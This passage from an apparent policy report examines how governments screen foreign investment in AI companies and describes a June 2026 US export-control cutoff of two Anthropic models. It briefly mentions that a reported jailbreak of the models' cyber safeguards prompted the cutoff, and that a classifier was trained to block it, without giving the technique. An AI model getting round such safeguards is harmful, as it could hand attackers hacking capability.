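Strict security has drawbacks. RAND, which studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, warns that overly strict rules could slow innovation and keep small firms out. Rules about staff are especially difficult. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report that Trump officials considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, until the industry objected. The Biden memorandum had treated the arrival of skilled foreign researchers as a national security priority, because so much of the American AI industry depends on them.

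### What the Just Security proposals would add

In a November 2026 article, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to the companies as a business decision. This puts them close to the third position, since they are concerned with the security of American companies whether or not foreigners own shares in them.

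The principle would go further than current policy. NSPM-11 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships by early October 2026, but only with "willing" companies. The help includes threat intelligence, joint testing, staff vetting and better protection for data centres. IAPS likewise proposes that the labs and the National Security Agency cooperate voluntarily. A lab that finds such measures slow or expensive can decline them, even though much of the harm from a theft of its weights would fall on other people.

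If the government took responsibility for security at frontier labs, it could require a minimum level of protection at all of them, including those with no foreign shareholders. Those labs may also have poor security, but CFIUS can act only when there is a foreign investment.

Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, identifies emergency economic powers, FIRRMA and export-control law as ways the President can already restrict foreign investment in AI companies and exports of their systems. But if a domestic lab refused an order to improve its own security, compelling it might require new legislation. Presidential directives are also easy to undo, as the fate of the October 2024 memorandum shows.

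Just Security's profile *Tal Feldman* says that the article's lead author, a Yale law student and former government AI engineer, planned to spend a summer on the legal policy team at OpenAI, one of the companies concerned. OpenAI might welcome government help with security but would have less reason to welcome compulsory standards, so the connection doesn't clearly bias him towards the article's conclusion.

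Treating security as a public responsibility would help most against hackers and insiders. It could also limit what an investor learns, but it would do much less to limit an investor's influence. A perfectly secure lab could still build a data centre where its largest shareholder wanted one, or soften its policies before the next funding round. Even so, the public record contains a conviction of an employee for stealing AI secrets but none of a shareholder, which is a good reason to put additional money into the labs' own security before funding more reviews of small passive stakes.

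## How do other governments vet investors in their AI companies?

Britain, France, Canada and China can all stop a foreigner from buying an AI company, but only China is known to have blocked the takeover of an AI developer. The other three have let foreign investors put large sums into their AI companies, but their laws are getting broader. A Dechert comparison of 11 countries and regions, described by MLex (2026), found that many governments now review smaller stakes and treat advanced technology and sensitive data as national security matters.

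| Place | What brings a stake under review | Who decides | AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Over 25% of a company doing listed AI work; less if it gives material influence | A cabinet minister | SoftBank bought the chip designer Graphcore in 2024, with clearance |
| France | Control, or over 25% of the votes for investors from outside Europe's single market | The economy minister | The Dutch company ASML bought 11% of Mistral, below the threshold |
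| Canada | Any stake that could harm national security | The industry minister; the cabinet for a block | Cohere agreed to buy Germany's Aleph Alpha |
| China | Control of a company with important technology | An office in the state planning agency | The office blocked Meta's purchase of Manus |

### Britain's compulsory notice

Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer needs approval before taking more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company that does certain work in a sensitive sector. According to Paul, Weiss' *UK government confirms changes to NSIA mandatory notification sectors* (2026), the buyer needs approval again before its stake rises above 50% or reaches 75%, and also before it gains the power to pass or block shareholder resolutions. These rules apply to British buyers too, and a deal completed without approval is legally void.

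AI is one of the 17 sensitive sectors, but the duty to notify doesn't cover every AI company. The regulations that define the sectors, *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), cover AI research and products only if they serve one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security. The list predates ChatGPT, but a frontier lab would probably still qualify because its models can recognise objects in pictures and find flaws in software. The lab could argue, though, that it builds its models for no particular purpose.

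The UK government plans to replace this test. Its March 2026 response to a public consultation, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*, proposed to cover companies that create or modify AI systems and leave out most that only use them. A bank with a licensed chatbot would no longer need to consider the AI category. Some respondents asked for a threshold based on computing power, but the government's list of changes does not include one.

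The new rules may also cover some companies that test AI models. Respondents suggested covering only sensitive testing, such as safety and security testing of frontier models, and the government agreed to tie the rules for these companies more closely to national security. A foreign investor buying 30% of a British company that tests models for dangerous abilities might then need approval. The changes still needed legislation in July, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). They still needed it in late September, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank.

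Buyers of stakes of 25% or less can choose whether to notify the British government, but it can call in a deal for review if the buyer gains material influence, the concept the CMA used in its rulings on the labs' cloud partnerships. It can do so for up to five years after the deal closes, according to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026). A fund with 3% of a lab and an observer seat might well have no material influence, so it would be more likely to come under review in the United States than in Britain.

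A cabinet minister makes the decision, and Louise Haigh took over that role in July 2026. The minister has 30 working days to clear a notified deal or call it in for assessment. The assessment takes another 30 working days, which the minister can extend by 45.

### How often Britain intervenes

Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026) counts 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026. The government called in 54 notified deals and six that nobody had notified. AI featured in 7% of these call-ins, or about four deals, down from 21% the year before. Data infrastructure featured in 30%. The government also issued nine final orders, which block a deal or impose conditions. Three concerned data infrastructure and none was in the AI category, so the government intervened more often over data infrastructure than over AI developers.

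The one blocked deal was a Chinese-backed purchase of assets from Versarien, a graphene company. Chinese investors accounted for 2% of accepted notifications but were involved in three of the nine final orders. Baker McKenzie points out that the figures leave out deals the parties abandoned before an order. But Britain publishes a notice of each final order, so the public would learn if the government blocked a foreign investment in an AI company.

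The sale of Graphcore, a British designer of AI chips, shows why a government might approve a foreign takeover. Investors valued the company at $2.8 billion in 2020, but SoftBank reportedly paid about $500 million for it in 2024, less than Graphcore had raised. According to UKTN (2024), people close to the deal had feared that a security review would delay it. Maginative's *SoftBank Acquires UK AI Chip Startup Graphcore* reports that the sale was cleared under the National Security and Investment Act. Blocking the sale would have prevented Japanese ownership but would not have given Graphcore the money to compete with Nvidia.

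The Act also applies to intellectual property, even when nobody buys shares. In July 2022, the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company, a case described in Paul Hastings' *UK blocks transfer of graphene assets on national security grounds*. The government was concerned about possible military uses.

The Act does not cover Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, Britain's leading AI company, because the government can call in for review only deals made since November 2020. The same purchase today would need approval if DeepMind's work fell within the Act's AI category.

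### What the new EU regulation will require

In the European Union, national governments vet investors, and a new EU regulation will set minimum standards for their screening. Baker McKenzie's *The revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted the regulation on 8 June 2026. Paul, Weiss' *The new EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026) says every member state must update its rules by 17 January 2028. Until then, national law decides which AI investments need approval.

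From 2028, foreign investors will need prior authorisation to invest in EU companies that research or develop AI systems meeting certain criteria, according to Noerr's *European Parliament votes on new FDI Screening Regulation*. Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*, which is based on Commission press releases, describes the focus as general-purpose AI "with relevance to space or defence". A company that sells a chatbot only to civilian customers might therefore fall outside the screening that the EU requires. But an army could use almost any capable general-purpose model, so the rule's reach will depend on how national authorities interpret "relevance". These authorities can also screen investments that the EU doesn't require them to.

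The regulation also covers foreigners who invest through an EU subsidiary, as Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026) notes. An American company could not avoid review in France by buying through its Dutch subsidiary. According to the European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026), only high-risk cases will go to the EU's system for cooperation between governments, and the member state will still make the final decision.

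The regulation may not change much in practice, because nearly every member state already screens foreign investment. Cyprus, the last without a system, was due to start one in April 2026. A&O Shearman expects substantial differences between countries to remain (*EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul*, 2026).

### France, Mistral and ASML

France already screens some investment in AI. An investor from outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) needs the economy minister's approval to take control of a French company that does sensitive work, or to acquire more than 25% of its votes (10% if the company is listed). Investors from inside the area need approval only to take control. France's list of sensitive work includes AI research intended for use in fields such as defence or critical infrastructure, so coverage depends partly on what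 the technology is for, as it does in Britain.

Mistral, a Paris company that develops large language models, would probably qualify because it announced a partnership with the defence company Helsing in February 2025. That September, ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round. ASML received about 11% of Mistral and an advisory seat on its strategic committee.

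ASML apparently needed no approval from the French government for its stake in Mistral, because it is Dutch and 11% does not give it control. The new EU regulation would not change that, because ASML is not the subsidiary of a non-EU company, although many of its shareholders are American. By contrast, a foreign investor with 11% of an American lab and a board or observer seat would very likely come within CFIUS's jurisdiction.

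American investors also joined the round, including Nvidia and the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed. None is publicly known to hold 25% of Mistral's votes, the threshold for French review of an investor without control. French screening could stop an American company from buying Mistral outright, but it has not stopped Americans from investing. The French state also invested, through its development bank, Bpifrance. ASML's investment gave Mistral a large European shareholder without French officials having to block an American one.

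### Canada and Cohere

Canada's law has the widest reach of the four. According to the law firm Blakes (2026), the Investment Canada Act applies to all investments in the country by non-Canadians. The government can review even a 1% stake if it might harm national security, and its guidelines list AI among the sensitive technologies. The industry minister runs the review with the public safety minister, and the federal cabinet can block the deal or order a sale.

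Canada also conducts a separate review of large takeovers to determine whether they would bring the country a net benefit. The financial thresholds for this review depend on the buyer's home country and the structure of the deal. According to the law firm BLG, the lowest is C$5 million, for some indirect purchases by investors from countries outside the World Trade Organization.

Buyers of minority stakes generally do not have to notify the Canadian government in advance. A 2024 law will require them to file before closing if they invest in listed sectors and would gain both technical access and certain rights, such as choosing a director. These conditions are close to the American test for a covered investment. In July 2026, the law firm Blakes described the filing requirement as still forthcoming.

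Cohere, Canada's best-known AI developer, faced Germany's rules as a foreign buyer when it agreed in April 2026 to combine with the German company Aleph Alpha under the Cohere name. BNN Bloomberg's *Canadian AI firm Cohere to merge with German company Aleph Alpha* (2026) describes the aim as an independent alternative to the global technology giants. The companies called the deal a merger, but BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play* cites a source who said Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha.

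The combined company was reportedly worth about $20 billion. The Logic cites a German press report that Cohere's shareholders would get 90% of it and Aleph Alpha's 10%. According to BetaKit's source, Cohere would stay mostly Canadian-owned and keep its intellectual property in Canada.

Much of the screening therefore fell to Germany, which requires approval when a non-EU buyer takes 20% or more of a company that makes certain kinds of AI. Germany had less to protect than before, because Aleph Alpha had stopped building its own foundation models in mid-2024. Canada could in principle review the 10% going to Aleph Alpha's shareholders, because Canadian law covers minority stakes.

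Canada has mainly used public money to support Cohere. In 2024, its government promised up to C$240 million towards Cohere's computing capacity. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, said in heise online's *AI Collaboration* that "we take care of our champions", including through government contracts. Cohere has also raised money from American companies such as Nvidia, Oracle and Salesforce.

### Why China stopped Meta from buying Manus

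Manus is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as research and coding with little supervision. The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect built it and moved to Singapore in mid-2025. Meta announced in December that it was buying the company and began adding the technology to its products. China opened a review the following month, citing concerns about data transfers and foreign ownership, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*.

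On 27 April 2026, China's foreign investment security review office prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to unwind it. The office is part of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) identifies the legal basis as the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, which took effect in 2021. Beijing had never publicly used the mechanism before, according to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* (2026).

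The Measures require a foreign investor to file before taking control of a Chinese business in fields such as important information technology. Owning half of the equity counts as control, and so does a smaller stake that gives the investor significant influence over matters such as management or technology. Meta's purchase of all of Manus clearly met that test, but it was less clear whether the deal legally counted as an investment in China, since Manus had moved to Singapore.

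The office did not answer that question publicly. It issued a one-sentence statement that gave no reasons and, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), did not name Meta. The law firm O'Melveny points out that the order refers to the Manus "project" instead of a particular company, perhaps to emphasise that officials were looking past the corporate structure to the Chinese business behind it. On that reading, a start-up cannot escape review by moving its headquarters if its founders, research or core technology still have ties to China.

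Undoing the purchase was harder than prohibiting it, because Meta had already paid and taken on Manus staff when the order came, as Quartz (2026) reported. A court or regulator can make a buyer return shares but can't take back what engineers have already explained to new colleagues. This is a good reason for governments to require approval before a deal closes, as Britain does.

China has also moved to limit American minority investment in its AI companies. Around the time of the decision, Chinese agencies told the model developers Moonshot AI and StepFun to refuse American money without advance clearance, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, faces similar limits. These instructions are known from press reports rather than a published rule, so it is unclear how small a stake they cover and whether every Chinese lab received them. The planning agency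 said publicly in April that it would examine foreign investment in Chinese AI companies more closely.

### American limits on investment in Chinese AI

The United States also restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies. President Biden ordered these controls on outbound investment in August 2023, and the rules took effect on 2 January 2025. They also cover companies that work on advanced chips or quantum technology, and they treat companies in Hong Kong and Macau as Chinese. American investors must notify the Treasury of some investments and may not make others. Unlike CFIUS, the Treasury does not approve deals one by one, so investors must work out for themselves which category a deal falls into.

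For AI, the category depends partly on how much computing the company's most demanding model uses in training. The rules ban investment in a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and require notice above 10²³. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the ban starts at 10²⁴. The ban also applies to any system meant for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, however much computing it used.

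Moonshot's Kimi K2 model, released in July 2025, shows where the thresholds fall. It uses 32 billion parameters to process each token, or fragment of text, and it trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. A common estimate is six calculations per parameter per token:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

One of Moonshot's models used about 30 times the training compute at which US investors must notify the Treasury, but less than a third of the level at which investment is banned. Judging by that model alone, an American fund could have invested in Moonshot as long as it notified the Treasury and the model had no prohibited use. Moonshot's later models may have crossed the threshold for a ban.

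Manus drew attention from both the American and Chinese governments. In May 2025, Semafor reported that the Treasury had asked the American venture firm Benchmark about its investment in the start-up. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly concluded that the rules didn't apply, partly because Manus built its agent on other companies' models. Less than a year after the Treasury's inquiry, Chinese officials stopped an American company from buying Manus.

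Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), proposed in October 2026, would carry out that law. The proposed rule would still require notice of some investments and ban others, and would reuse existing definitions where the new law allows. The public can comment until 7 December 2026. Dechert explains that the current rules stay in force until the Treasury issues final ones.

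The Treasury says it received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, covering both chips and AI. That figure excludes any investments the rules deterred.

### Do these laws keep AI companies in local hands?

Outside China, the reviews have rarely changed who owns an AI developer. Britain let SoftBank buy Graphcore, and American investors hold stakes in both Mistral and Cohere. The British and French thresholds are a large part of the reason. AI companies usually raise money from many investors who each buy far less than 25%, so foreigners can supply a large share of the capital without any of them needing approval. Canada can review smaller stakes but doesn't yet require most of their buyers to file.

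These laws could still protect local control if someone tried to buy a leading developer outright. An American company considering a bid for Mistral would expect a French review, which may deter it from bidding. The small number of blocked deals therefore understates the laws' effect, as it does for CFIUS. But blocking a buyer doesn't give a company the money it needs to stay independent. Graphcore ran short of money before anyone had to decide whether a foreigner could own it.

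France and Canada have directed domestic capital to their AI companies mostly by spending public money. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, invested in Mistral, and the Canadian government subsidised Cohere's computing. Neither government is known to have made an AI company replace a foreign shareholder with a local one.

Unlike the other governments covered here, China has blocked a foreign takeover of a company that had already left the country, and it reportedly requires leading developers to get clearance before they accept American money. The clearance requirement pushes these developers towards Chinese investors, as do the American outbound rules, which make American funds more reluctant to invest. If an American fund decides against investing in a Chinese lab, outsiders usually can't tell which government's rules were responsible.

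## What happened when Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models?

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's two most capable models, whether or not they owned a stake in the company. It used export controls, which are legally separate from foreign-investment review. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for Americans too.

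### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a republished *Financial Times* report, cites people close to the matter as saying that agencies within the Commerce Department had approved the launch. If so, the department restricted the model days after its own testers had approved it.

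On Friday 12 June, after Amazon reported a way round the safeguards, officials called Anthropic and asked it to take Fable 5 down, but Anthropic kept the model running. At 5:21 that afternoon, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to export either model or transfer it "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

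This was formally a licence requirement, not a ban, but Anthropic had no licence, so it immediately had to keep the two models from all foreigners, including its own foreign employees. It disabled both models for all customers that night and left its older models running.

### Why Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality

Under the export rules, a person in the United States is foreign unless they are a citizen or a lawful permanent resident. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, and a payment card shows the country where it was issued, but neither distinguishes a French student in Boston from an American classmate.

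Citizenship was even harder to check for business customers. Many people use Claude through another company's product, so Anthropic may know the company but not the user. An American company with an account may also have foreign engineers, so even a list of trusted American customers would not have solved the problem, because each customer would have had to separate its staff by citizenship.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It made American customers feel the effects of the order. But the order was also hard to comply with in practice, since it took effect immediately and Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties.

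Anthropic's new right to collect citizenship data could make it easier to obey a similar order without cutting off American customers, who would then have less reason to complain about the order.

### Is using a model on an American server an export?

The Commerce Department used an is-informed letter under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which avoids public rule-making. Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*. The June letter reached much further. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the letter's two legal grounds, the military-intelligence risk and interim controls on emerging technologies, to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

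The order also relied on the idea of a deemed export. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law treats that as an export to India. This idea fits model weights reasonably well, because an employee who can open the file has received the technology. Export law probably covers such access, according to both Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review.

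When an ordinary user in Toronto uses a model on an American server, they receive only its answers, and the weights stay in the United States. The Commerce Department had previously considered that using software this way is not an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions saying so, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the department's website.

In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control foreigners' remote use of American technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that current law doesn't cover remote use. The bill is reasonable evidence of that, though legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

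Commerce could reply that a model's answers can leak the technology through distillation, because a rival can train its own model on them. But Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software, from which a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code. Export rules still exclude the finished program from deemed exports, and Commerce has said that potential access to technology is not a release of it.

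Rozenshtein considers the other argument, that some answers are themselves controlled technology. An answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool might qualify, and it does cross the border. This seems the better argument, but it covers only dangerous answers, not recipes or translations. To justify cutting off all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Fable's safeguards could not block the dangerous ones. Lutnick's letter also targeted the models rather than any particular kind of answer.

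Anthropic might have argued that the rules exempt software its maker has already distributed widely, a defence the Harvard Law Review considers plausible. But this would have been hard to reconcile with Anthropic's best argument, that users never receive the model.

On these arguments, Commerce had a fairly strong legal basis for controlling the weights but a weak one for controlling ordinary use. No court has decided the question, because the lawsuit brought by Legion, a customer with staff in Canada that makes legal technology, ended once access returned. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic chose to cooperate with the government rather than sue.

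### The government's case and Anthropic's answer

Officials publicly justified the cutoff mainly by citing the flaw that Amazon had found in Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the workaround gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities.

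To support its claim that the flaw was minor, Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot. It reported that many of them found the same software weaknesses Fable had found. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a weakness, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic has an interest in these results, but it named the models, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

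The government has not published an evaluation of its own. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Kessler said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's testing body, does such assessments. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

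According to an official cited in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, the restrictions were also meant to keep Fable locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems against attack, which might take a few weeks. An export control is an odd way to protect those systems, because it doesn't stop American criminals from using the model. This one kept Fable from domestic attackers only because Anthropic had to disable it for everyone.

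In his letter, Lutnick stressed the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would get hold of the models. This reason fits the law best, since one of the two powers he cited depends on such a risk. Bloomberg noted that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Mayer Brown nevertheless thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear some factual basis. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* also mentioned a report that a Chinese group had gained access to the model.

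The last complaint was about Anthropic's conduct. One official told Fox Business that the company had shown "recklessness" and had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. A White House official told Politico that the government had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic's side described a call with no details, only a request to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes.

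Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to take the model down before they sent the letter. Sacks said that Amodei refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, whereas Anthropic's source said only that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic may have offered to work on a fix while keeping Fable online. A refusal to withdraw the model would explain why officials lost patience, but it isn't by itself a ground for an export control.

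Critics suspected the government of acting on a grudge, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court and the order did not cover rival models with comparable abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by writing that "every passing day" justified his earlier decision to remove the company from his department. But an official told the *Financial Times* that a fix for the flaw could end the dispute, and the controls ended once Anthropic made one, which is some evidence that the flaw mattered to the government.

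### How the controls ended

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Until then, the order had kept some of Anthropic's researchers from using the models while the company tried to repair Fable's safeguards. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios, and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

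Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the model. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Commerce withdrew its controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

The government kept some influence after the legal restrictions ended. Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with officials on which other partners, including foreign ones, would get Mythos 5. It promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, report serious flaws quickly and provide computing power for official research. Some of these promises extended work the company had been doing for nearly two years. No law requires a company to get approval for an AI model, but Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with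 Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration also calls the Department of War, was about how the American military could use Claude and had nothing to do with foreign shareholders. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two government purchasing laws, which Anthropic (2026) distinguishes in a court brief. Some websites wrongly attribute this decision to CFIUS. The Pentagon's security agency had earlier vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it to handle top-secret work.

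According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, for which it considered Claude too unreliable. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

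Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Formal designations followed in early March. Anthropic challenged them in two courts, which have reached different results:

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
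|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Main finding | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon had ample support for excluding Claude from its systems |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

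The rulings conflict less than they appear to in the table, because they concerned government actions of different scope. Judge Rita Lin, in California, rejected the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic but accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier. The appeals court upheld a narrower measure that bars Claude from the Pentagon's information systems, even when contractors run it there. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that officials had ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

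The courts disagree about whether there was a real risk. By the time of Lin's ruling, government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no more dangerous than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. They relied instead on distrust of Anthropic, which Lin thought came from the company's public criticism. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, report that the appeals court left it to Hegseth to weigh such risks, and they list the case as unresolved in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to hear the case because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

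In its June order, Commerce treated Anthropic's models as too dangerous for foreigners to use, whereas the Pentagon's designation restricted the American military because the Pentagon treated the company itself as too risky. Yet officials and company executives told the *Financial Times* in June that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's most advanced models.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

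On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a gentler way for the government to examine new models. It told security agencies to build a secret test of AI models' hacking abilities. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that developers could then volunteer an unreleased model to find out whether it counted as "covered". They could give the government access for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use.

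The order expressly ruled out any compulsory licence. Just Security argued that the President couldn't lawfully have created one without a statute anyway. But according to Fox Business, officials had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new arrangements. That may explain why they reacted so strongly when Anthropic didn't withdraw the model.

OpenAI took a different course two weeks later, introducing GPT-5.6 on 26 June as a limited preview for a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

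The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI had little choice after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The think tank doesn't cite a threat against OpenAI, and the company may have shared the government's worries about security. But Kessler's remark in July about the "tools" available to his bureau supports the argument, because he was answering a question about labs that might not volunteer.

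The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the government applies the same test to every company. The Center for American Progress points out that under secret rules, a president could hold back one company's model while letting through a model from a rival his family had invested in.

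There is some agreement on a remedy. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials turn to emergency controls and private pressure because they lack a standard process. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the government restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe model if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Kessler was less keen on detailed rules and told Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

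### Controlling access and vetting investors

CFIUS and the Commerce Department can both act against foreigners on security grounds, but their powers affect a lab in different ways:

| | CFIUS review | The June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A foreign investor in a particular deal | Every foreign user of two models |
| Speed | Up to 120 days, or longer if the parties refile | Immediate |
| Who decides | A committee of nine members; the President if a deal is blocked | The Commerce Secretary |
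| The company's chance to respond | Written questions and negotiation before a decision | Phone calls on the same day |
| Allies | Exemptions for some investors from four countries | No exemptions by country |

CFIUS reviews foreign investment, while the letter restricted access to models, so neither can replace the other. Singapore's GIC owned more than 1% of Anthropic, but in June its staff in Singapore lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. CFIUS could have forced out every foreign shareholder, and foreign customers could still have used Claude. The letter did not affect anyone's shares or votes, though it may have created a duty to report some new investments.

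Commerce's speed would be valuable if a newly released model really were helping attackers, because a CFIUS-style review could take months. But that speed meant the June letter did not get the outside review that the State, Defense and Energy departments give ordinary export licence applications.

Four House members from both parties asked who could restore access, what evidence Commerce had relied on and whether it had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In a CFIUS case, the parties would know from the start who was making the decision and roughly when to expect it, even if they never saw the secret evidence.

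An appeal is difficult under either system. Courts can review little beyond procedure when a President blocks an investment, and the export-control law exempts decisions made under it from the general statute for challenging federal agencies. A company would normally have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority, and the unsettled meaning of "export" gave it a serious case. But a lab losing customers every day may not be able to wait for a judgment, so it may prefer a deal with the department even if its case is strong.

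The two systems also treat friendly countries differently. A British investor can qualify for an exemption from CFIUS review of minority stakes, but the June letter gave a British hospital the same legal status as a Russian intelligence agency. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said export controls were "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, since allies were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence at the time.

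CFIUS can change who sits on a company's board or votes its shares, which Commerce can't do with an is-informed letter. But a lab can avoid CFIUS's conditions by turning down the investor's money. Anthropic had no similar way to avoid Commerce's letter in June. The letter gave the company an urgent reason to accept officials' requests, though it did not formally let them dictate how it trained its models. Within 18 days, the government had obtained a stricter safeguard and a say in which organisations could use Mythos 5. It could not easily have used a foreign fund's purchase of 1% of the company to demand either one.

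## Have sudden cut-offs damaged allied trust and safety cooperation?

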